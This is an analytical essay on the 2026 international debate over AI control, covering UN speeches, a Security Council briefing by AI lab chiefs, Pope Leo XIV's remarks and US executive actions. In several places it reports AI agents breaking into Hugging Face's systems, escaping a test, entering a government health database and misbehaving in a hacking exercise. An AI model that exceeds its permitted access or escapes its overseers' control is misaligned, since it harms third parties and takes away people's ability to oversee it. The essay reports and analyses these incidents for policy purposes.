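The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told business leaders on the sidelines of the Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and that "AI for good" would be the main focus when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This can't have been a direct reply to Trump, because the Prime Minister's Office had published *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) that morning, hours before Trump spoke. In the same press release, the office celebrated Britain's firing of an American torpedo from an undersea drone. Carter's *British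 PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (2026) reports that Burnham also promoted an AI alliance with the United States and presented Britain as a possible bridge between countries.

Mediation has limits here because the United States belongs to the G20, which works by consensus, so a single global standard agreed there would need Trump's consent. By 30 November Burnham was stressing a simpler goal, telling a committee of MPs that nations must urgently unite behind one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Governments can sign a principle like that without agreeing on a single test.

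Countries outside the race between the United States and China had a different fear, that they would be left behind. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said at a conference in Kigali in April 2025 that Africa must not fall behind and have to catch up once again. Controls that slow frontier AI development might give such countries time to catch up, but rules about who may have the strongest models could shut them out for good. Not every poorer country put access first. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe", according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

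Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine was talking about a different problem, the use of AI in war. He told the Assembly there was already a real possibility that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that "we need peace before we reach that point". Leaders who ask for control of drones are asking for something different from those who ask for control of chatbots, and an agreement on either might do nothing about a swarm of escaped agents.

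The opinion column *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. This is mostly fair as a description of the speeches, but less true of what governments do. Macron wants oversight but also wants France to compete in the AI race, and few of the leaders who asked for rules offered to hold back their own AI industries.

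### The Security Council session

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to call a ministerial meeting on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the issue belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That argument was about misuse, but most of the recent evidence concerned loss of control.

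Barrot compared AI to the atom, saying the international community had to regulate that too to get the benefits and avoid the worst. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua news agency report, he said AI development must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN.

On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A state could now tell the Council about an incident in its own systems, which is closer to the Council's usual work than a break-in at a private company.

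Four outsiders briefed the members. Yoshua Bengio of the UN scientific panel and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, spoke by video.

Bengio criticized the companies most harshly. He said of the agents' behaviour over the summer, "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. The common definition matters because without it, one company could report an agent that posts junk on a stranger's website while another reports only break-ins, and nobody could tell from the totals whose models are worse.

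He also called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require companies to get permission from an authority, presumably before training or releasing a model. Neither the Call for Control nor the later Paris Call goes that far, and even the EU's AI Act doesn't.

Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards to measure models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of power grids and similar systems to warn one another, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

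Amodei repeated much of the international part of his essay, including the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security. Verification would make the rest hard to fake, but Washington and Beijing would find it the hardest part to accept because it would let foreigners learn what their best models can do.

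Delangue, the only one of the four who spoke for a victim, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Hugging Face had relied on its own records to work out what was happening to it, which is probably why he wants everyone to have them. Publishing full traces would carry some risk, since a trace of a successful break-in also shows how to carry out another. A company could remove passwords and temporarily withhold unrepaired flaws, but somebody would have to decide what to remove.

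Delangue also objected to the tone of the day, warning the Council against fear-based stories about AI, science-fiction imagery, and language that treats the software as a person. He thinks the greater danger is an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers, a few companies or a few countries have much stronger systems than everybody else, and he wants open-source tools to spread that power. Trump might have agreed with the part about science fiction, but Delangue asked for stronger global standards in the same speech, so he did not support Trump's main position.

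### What the United States, China and Russia said

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason "to pause its further development" or to constrain it through new global governance. He invited allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". He accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios had said nearly the same to the Council a year earlier, but this time the heads of two of America's leading AI developers had just asked the Council for common international standards.

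His wording leaves a little room for secure channels and incident reports, which do not need a world regulator. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to explore a notification mechanism between their countries. Kratsios would have more trouble with common standards, because someone has to write them and decide when a model fails.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, defended the executives' warnings. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He didn't name Trump, but his was among the most direct responses to the word "hoax" from any minister that day.

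China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke about AI's dangers and criticised the United States without naming it. He objected to powers that seek "digital hegemony" and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces countries to choose sides over technology. He asked for equal attention to development and security, and for more open-source AI. China's leading companies release many of their models as open source. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

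That is a real difference from Trump, though Beijing gives up little, since China has a veto in the Security Council and would help write any rules the General Assembly negotiated. Fu's programme would spread the benefits of AI widely, but its open-source releases would conflict with some kinds of control because a dangerous model would be harder to withdraw.

Of the other permanent members, Russia came closest to the American position, though it did not call the danger a hoax. Its deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks begins with keeping AI under human control, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and to rest on consensus, which would let a single government block an agreement. Russia's position is close to what Kratsios told the Delhi summit about local governance. The similarity is awkward for the Trump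 administration, which objects to UN bodies partly because authoritarian governments have influence there.

Roytburg had reported before the session that France also invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to make statements, but they do not seem to have spoken. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that a French official listed only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue the day before, and 尚 and 谭 name the same four afterwards. The Chinese developers' absence mattered because Altman and Amodei described what a responsible developer would do, and nobody from a Chinese company was there to say whether it would do the same.

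The session was a briefing, in which speakers address the Council and members state their positions. Accounts of it mention no resolution or joint statement. All 15 members, including the United States, would have had to agree to a formal statement by the Council's president. Two months later, on 24 November, Guterres was still asking the Council for "common baselines" for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

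### Jensen Huang and the split in the industry

Altman and Musk had publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most frontier models run on, told CBS News in September that he agreed with Trump that safety concerns about AI were overblown. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) reports Huang's comments and that the Pope himself brought up Huang's opposition to limits.

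Huang had been giving his reasons for more than a year. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said of Amodei, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says." He accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang said that safe AI should be developed "in the open" and not "in a dark room". In January 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". He argued that constant pessimism scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

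The point about openness is good, and the July incident partly supports it, since Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. But openness to inspection is different from giving a model away, and Amodei had offered inspection.

Huang's argument about investment is weaker. Investment in AI can make it safer, as investment in cars paid for better brakes, but only if some of the money goes to safety. Amodei complains that companies are improving what models can do faster than they are learning to control them, and more investment divided the same way would not change this. Huang also gave both explanations before July 2026, so neither deals with agents that had already broken out of a test.

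Altman and Bengio, meanwhile, both said that AI companies can slow down, which Amodei's plan tends to obscure. Bengio told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature", and said of the developers, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman denied that OpenAI was locked in a race and unable to slow down, and said it had slowed down alone before and would do so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). If so, OpenAI doesn't need to wait for the UN. Amodei answered that the risks are bigger than any one company. That is true, since one careful company cannot prevent an accident at another, but it can still prevent its own accidents.

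### Do the companies gain from alarm?

People who distrust the warnings make two accusations. The simpler one is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a model could take over the internet also implies that it is extremely capable. Amodei's remarks to the Security Council gave these critics some support, because they combined a warning about humanity's future with the kind of promotion normally expected from a chief executive. He presented a discovery Anthropic had just announced, which might lead to a new method of editing genes, and said the company believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing AI's risks.

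Bengio himself acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but he said the agents' behaviour is well documented and independent experts have confirmed it. This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is made up, even if the companies also enjoy the publicity.

The other accusation is regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On *No Priors*, Huang said no company should ask governments for more regulation, and he called the motives of those who do "deeply conflicted". Amodei answered Sacks within days by pointing to a Californian safety law that Anthropic had supported. Its main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it spares the start-ups that Anthropic was accused of trying to crush.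 This is a convincing defence of that law but a weaker defence of pacing, because the rivals Anthropic most needs to worry about are large companies too.

Altman's record is harder to interpret. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that making companies get approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may support rules only when they are a distant prospect. But he probably didn't want licences mainly to keep competitors out, because he dropped the idea a few months after DeepSeek's cheap model had frightened the American industry.

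The four speakers' requests to the Council are better evidence than anyone's character. A licence is the rule most likely to protect established firms, since they can afford the lawyers and the tests. Bengio, the speaker who asked for one, runs a non-profit research organisation, LawZero. According to Xinhua, the three executives asked for standards, verification, incident reports and shared records. Incident reporting is most burdensome for the companies that run the most agents, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Common standards could still become a barrier if the large developers wrote them, so governments have a reason to draft them themselves.

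Everyone in the dispute has something to sell or promote. Delangue recommended open-source models, which his company hosts. Bengio asked for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, which his organisation works on. Musk signed the open letter for a pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company. Huang has the most obvious interest, because a slower race could mean fewer orders for chips, though Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If commercial interest is a reason to ignore Amodei, it is an equally good reason to ignore Huang and everyone else who builds the technology.

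The companies' behaviour is better evidence of their sincerity than their interests are. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. This looks bad, though it isn't quite hypocrisy. Amodei had said that pacing would not stop technical progress, and both companies had probably finished most of the work on those models before his essay appeared. The leaders of both companies promised the Council that they would slow down when safety required it. That promise will mean something when one of them loses money by holding back a finished model that a competitor is about to match. At Anthropic, at least, the outside evaluators who had started work by November should be able to tell whether that happens.

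## How did Pope Leo XIV contradict Trump?

On 28 September 2026, Pope Leo XIV told reporters that people should take warnings about AI seriously and that he did not think they were "fake news". He did not name Trump, who had mocked those warnings at the UN six days earlier. Unlike the company leaders who had spoken at the Security Council, Leo was not selling AI products.

### The question and the answer

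Leo comes from Chicago and is the first pope from the United States. On his flight home from four days in France, he took questions from reporters, as popes usually do. The press conference lasted 23 minutes, with more than 80 reporters on board, according to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026). They also asked about sexual abuse in the Church, assisted dying, the far right in Europe and housing in Spain, so he can't have spent more than a few minutes on AI.

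A reporter asked Leo whether he worried that AI could cause a catastrophe or even wipe out humanity, and what the United States and China in particular should do to make it safe. Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and added, "I sleep at night." But he said the concerns of many AI specialists "should be taken seriously", and he rejected the description of those concerns as fake news.

Leo then mentioned something he had read that day about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had launched software to help secure AI agents. He said the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom he identified only by his job, claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI but also wanted "no limits placed and no government regulation".

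Leo said people needed to sit down and talk about this problem. He wanted political leaders, the heads of AI companies and social organisations to look together at what was already happening and what might come. According to ABC News, he thought closing our eyes and saying "Oh it's not going to happen" was "probably not the most responsible way" to deal with it.

Leo also described the Vatican's commission on AI. Peterson (2026), in *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*, writes that it began as a way to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City and to examine the risks and benefits. Leo said people from many fields had contacted the Vatican since he published a major document on AI in May. He wanted to keep AI from ever reaching a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He thought enough people were seriously interested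 in preventing this, but said "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing's going to happen".

The Vatican published a transcript of the press conference in Italian and French. In the Italian version, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), Leo says at the start that he will begin in English. The English quotations come from reporters on the plane, whose versions match almost word for word.

One clause is hard to follow in any version. After denying that the concerns were fake news, as some people had claimed, Leo added "to try and cause whether financial or some other kind of benefit". il Giornale's *Leone XIV a tutto campo* (2026) translates this as accusing the people who say "fake news" of seeking a benefit. But Leo may instead have been repeating their accusation that experts spread false alarms to make money. This second reading is more likely because critics had been accusing the AI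 companies of that for weeks, and, according to Lotz, Huang had suggested in September that the panic was a way for the cybersecurity industry to find new business. Leo's criticism of Huang would also follow naturally from this reading.

The Tablet notes that Leo did not mention the United States or China directly, although the reporter had asked about both. He also gave no estimate of the danger. Earlier that month Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Leo asked people to listen to experts like Hubinger, which people can do without accepting his estimate. In the quoted parts of his answer, Leo did not ask for a treaty, a UN agency or a pause.

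### How direct was it?

Reuters, in the report The Straits Times carried, called the answer an "apparent rebuke" of Trump. Euronews also hedged, writing in *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026) that the Pope "appeared to target" the president, while ABC News put "Contradicting Trump" in its headline.

Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and Leo contradicted him by saying they deserve to be taken seriously. Leo also used "fake news", one of Trump's best-known phrases, and an American pope who follows the news would know that people associate it with Trump. But Trump hadn't used that phrase for these fears, and others had dismissed them too. David Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested they were a "psyop" before Trump posted anything. Leo's words "some have said" could refer to any of these people.

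The White House said Trump meant only the Democrats' use of the issue before the midterms, but his posts don't support that explanation, and the reporters on the plane had no reason to assume it. If the explanation is right, Leo hardly contradicted Trump, because Leo said nothing about Democrats.

Huang was the only individual Leo clearly criticised. Leo objected that Huang wanted guardrails without rules. Reuters described this as criticism of technology chief executives who argued that there should be no guardrails, which isn't quite right, because Huang had just announced some. A company can consistently offer safety software and oppose a law that makes customers use it, and Trump's position is much the same. But the software protects only the people who install it. In July, for example, Hugging Face had no control over which safety software OpenAI used.

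### What Leo had written in May

Leo had set out his position in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). He signed it on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is a papal letter on Church teaching and carries more authority than most Vatican documents.

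The signing took place on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to the factories and slums of the industrial revolution, and that connection explains much of the argument. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but also said that workers had a right to organise and to a wage they could live on, and that the state had to protect them. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of that encyclical. He said AI was part of another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

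At the UN, Trump also compared AI to the industrial revolution, but he argued that because AI was bigger, its growth should not be stifled. Leo focuses on what factories did to their workers and how long those workers waited for protection. The history supports both men up to a point. Industry eventually made workers in rich countries far better off, but laws on hours, safety and child labour were part of the reason, and factory owners often warned that such laws would ruin them.

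According to Peterson, Leo's encyclical urges governments, technology companies and the public to keep technological development at the service of humanity. Lotz writes that Leo accepts that AI is useful, but that his fears include that it could erode human judgement, deepen inequality and destabilise democracy. A model could do all three while a company kept full control of it, so Leo's case for rules does not depend on forecasts of an AI takeover.

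At the presentation, he also said that "very troubling voices" in the industry had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). These conversations helped convince him that AI "needs to be disarmed". He meant more than removing it from weapons; the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* quotes him as wanting to free AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

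ABC News says the encyclical also called for robust regulation and a slowdown. Leo was therefore arguing for a slower pace almost four months before Amodei published his essay, but the two may want to slow different things. Amodei proposes slowing only the development of frontier models. Leo's worries about work and judgement give him as much reason to want to slow the spread of existing models through offices, schools and armies.

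According to Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical is new mainly in its scope and authority. The Vatican had already analysed AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments issued in January 2025. With the encyclical, a pope made AI a central part of the Church's social teaching.

### Set against the UN speech

Trump and Leo disagree most clearly about whether to believe the people warning about AI. Trump told the General Assembly that these people had been wrong about the climate, and gave that as a reason to ignore them. Leo told reporters to listen to them. Trump's phrase "the same people" fits the papacy better than it fits Amodei, because Pope Francis devoted an encyclical to the environment in 2015 and Leo has continued to warn about global warming. Those warnings have held up, so the connection does not hurt Leo's credibility.

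Leo also wants governments to regulate AI, whereas Trump objected to anything that would stifle growth and relied on existing law and his own vigilance. Leo's complaint about Huang would apply equally to Trump, who regards himself as the only guardrail the country needs.

Trump and Leo disagree most deeply about winning. Trump told the Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and a technology that decides who dominates whom is close to what Leo wants to disarm. On the same flight Leo complained about rearmament more generally, saying that countries were spending huge sums on a military industry that profits a few people, and that the money could go towards hunger, housing and unemployment.

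Trump has the better argument on one point. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China may end up with the stronger systems. Leo had no answer to this on the plane, though the reporter had asked about both countries. He sensibly replied that leaders should meet and talk, but he did not say what either government should do if the other refused to slow down or cheated, while Amodei's plan at least includes verification.

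Leo's answer on international control conflicted with Trump's speech less than the headlines suggest. Leo asked for a conversation, which Trump had not refused. The White House meeting the next day brought together political leaders and AI executives, roughly as Leo had suggested, though he had also wanted social organisations there.

Catholic teaching goes much further than Leo did that evening. In 1963 John XXIII argued that worldwide problems need a public authority with worldwide reach. Benedict XVI called in 2009 for a "true world political authority", and Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI in his peace message for 1 January 2024. Someone who dislikes globalist schemes would find more to object to in these texts than in the Call for Control, which only proposed to explore creating an institution.

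The same teaching also includes a principle that Trump's officials might like, subsidiarity, which holds that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well for itself. Catholic Outlook notes that *Antiqua et Nova* applied this to AI and called for regulatory decisions to be spread across several levels of society. This is a little like Kratsios's statement in Delhi that AI governance "must be local". But subsidiarity also means that a larger body should take on a problem the smaller one can't handle, and no single country can handle an agent that breaks into servers in several others.

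The two men agree on a few other things. Both think AI is useful. Trump told the Assembly that "we have to be careful", and Leo was not panicking or saying that AI was going to kill everybody, the claim Trump had ridiculed.

### An old quarrel and a new subject

ABC News reports that Leo and Trump had already argued publicly in April 2026 over Leo's opposition to the American and Israeli war on Iran, and that Leo has also criticised the administration's crackdown on migrants. Leo seems reluctant to make the dispute personal. He told reporters on the papal plane that it was "not in my interest at all" to debate Trump, though he would keep preaching peace (AP, 2026). That may be why he spoke on 28 September of what "some" had said.

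The White House answered through the unnamed official who told Lotz what Trump had meant by "hoax". The official defended Trump's choice of word but did not address Leo's point that the experts deserve a hearing. On Sunday 27 September, the day before Leo's flight, Trump said he planned to have a late dinner with one of those experts, Amodei, whom he had attacked by name two weeks earlier.

Leo does not fit easily into the conspiracy that Trump described. He named AI as a central concern within days of becoming pope, eighteen months before the midterm elections. He also has nothing obvious to gain from a law that helps one AI company against another.

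### What a pope's opinion is worth here

Leo's opinion adds very little on the technical question of whether an AI agent could resist being shut down. He studied mathematics at university, but he has no special knowledge of the subject and didn't claim any. He relied on specialists, whose writing is a better guide to how large the danger is, though they disagree. Huang knows a lot about AI too, so even following Leo's advice to take the experts seriously means choosing among them.

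Conservative Catholics made a harsher version of this objection to Francis in 2015. Rick Santorum, a Catholic Republican then running for president, said the Church had gotten science wrong a few times and would be better off leaving it to scientists. Francis partly agreed, writing in his environmental encyclical that the Church does not presume to settle scientific questions or replace politics, but wants an honest debate. Leo's answer on the plane stayed within that limit, since he asked for a discussion and left the forecasts to others.

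Leo's independence gives his criticism some weight, though his contact with Anthropic qualifies it. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the company, said at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI needed "earnest, thoughtful, critics" without the financial incentives of technology executives, OSV News reported. Leo is such a critic, but in his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) he accepted Olah's invitation to "walk together", so a company with a large stake in the dispute had a place on the Pope's platform. A sceptic could reasonably ask how much of what Leo knows about the danger comes from people at Anthropic and its competitors.

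Leo has more to offer on the moral questions. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will do serious harm, but their estimate doesn't determine how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, or whether a machine may decide to kill a soldier. Popes and theologians have argued about consent, work and war for centuries. JD Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic, accepted a similar division of labour in May 2025, when he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was.

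Non-Catholics have no duty to accept Leo's conclusions and can judge his reasons as they would anyone else's. Those reasons depend partly on facts he leaves to specialists. If the danger is tiny, patients could die because a slowdown delayed a new drug. If the danger is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate, it is hard to think of a moral tradition that would allow a few companies to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

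## How does the speech fit with the controls Washington uses and negotiates?

The Trump administration accepts some control of AI. Three months before Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of AI, his government forced Anthropic to take its two strongest models off the market. It also got OpenAI to hold back a release. Three days after the speech, the White House announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents. Most of what the administration does is compatible with refusing control by the UN, but it is harder to reconcile with Trump's promise about growth or his mockery of people who see a danger in AI.

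### The order of 2 June

Trump's main written policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an almost identical order after it had already invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

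The process starts with classified tests of how well AI models can hack computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, helps run them. Its director decides how skilled at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting several other officials, including Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. This is meant to give people who defend power grids, hospitals and banks time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, count the 30 days back from the public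 release. Trump's order counts them back from the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer.

On paper, all of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to a legal analysis on Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one this way. He would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing one to rely on, and he cited none. But the clause limits only that section of the order, so the government could still use another law to keep a model off the market, and it did so ten days later.

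Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is the closest written equivalent to the Justice Department watch he mentioned at the UN. Prosecutors would struggle to use this instruction after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in on purpose.

The review is not designed for loss of control either. The NSA measures whether a model could hack a hospital, not whether it might do so without being asked. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, officials had no release to review.

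The administration describes the order as a cybersecurity measure. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cyber defences, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, which it called overreach that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That denial fit the order's text but soon no longer fit what the government did.

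### How Washington held back Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, describes it as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5, the model that later misbehaved in the British hacking exercise. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5. This forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

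Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a general rule normally involves. These powers suit machine tools and chip designs, but they can amount to a ban on a chatbot with customers all over the world, because the company cannot quickly establish every user's nationality. That is presumably why Anthropic withdrew the models for Americans as well.

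The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) in the legal journal Lawfare. Anthropic could not have avoided the interruption by using the voluntary review, which did not exist yet. Trump had given his officials 60 days from 2 June to design it.

Within two weeks, the administration was also pressing OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that, in response, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a risk consultancy's assessment. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to get the models to more people. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but the treatment of GPT-5.6 convinced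 him that it was not.

Critics on both the right and the left call this "de facto licensing". No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably ask first. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argues that the order created an involuntary system of preapproval from the start. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

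They are right about the effect, I'd say the record shows, though a real licence has advantages that this arrangement lacks.

 

An applicant for a licence can read the conditions in advance, gets an answer by some deadline and can usually appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these protections in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* also describes a pattern of government intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

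RANE warns that restrictions like these threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. This objection is more awkward for Trump because he told the General Assembly almost exactly the same thing about other people's restrictions.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Some people doubted that the withdrawal of Fable 5 had much to do with safety. One suspicion voiced on Transformer's page is that the model did not seriously frighten officials, who wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Officials and the company had been fighting for months over the military's use of Claude.

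The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Officials normally use that label to keep suppliers with ties to hostile countries out of military systems, and a company given it can lose business with defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

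Washington was using its power over an AI company to try to remove a limit the company had set on its own model. That was hardly control of AI in the sense used in Finland's appeal or Amodei's essay.

The quarrel makes it plausible that the June ban was vindictive, but does not prove it. The government also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later, although OpenAI had no such quarrel, so security fears explain the two cases better than a grudge does. Still, Anthropic had to withdraw models it was already selling, while OpenAI got a request before its launch, so the grudge may have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic.

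### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around Trump's deadline, but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In mid-October Conner still could not say which models it covered or who was allowed to see it. In November The Information reported that the government was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

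Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But officials could explain the procedure, including who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can object, without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also weakens the administration's argument about accountability to voters, who can remove a president but can't easily judge a policy they aren't allowed to read.

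Conner also asks whether the framework stops American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could not let British or French officials test a new model early. Much of the international cooperation that other governments proposed in the autumn depends on that kind of access, so the answer may matter more to them than Trump's speech.

### The White House accord of 29 September

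A week after the speech, Trump hosted AI industry leaders for lunch. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on his right and Elon Musk on his left, according to a seating chart he posted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also came. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, instead of Sam Altman. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended for the government. *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) also lists the heads of the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom and of Palantir, a data company that works for the military.

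Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promise "robust internal controls" over their models and will work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls are effective. A committee of each company's board will read the auditors' reports. Kumar writes that the companies also agreed to prevent their systems from getting into other people's computers in unintended ways, which is what happened in the July incident.

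The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

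Competitors have a reason to report one another's failures, but they can also all gain from low standards. A company that pays its own auditor also has some influence over how thoroughly the auditor checks its work. Courts can enforce a constitution, but nothing in the arrangement as Trump described it would make Meta hire another auditor if it dismissed its current one.

The accord Trump signed leaves room for regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes this sentence alongside his promise, made hours earlier, that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for guardrails.

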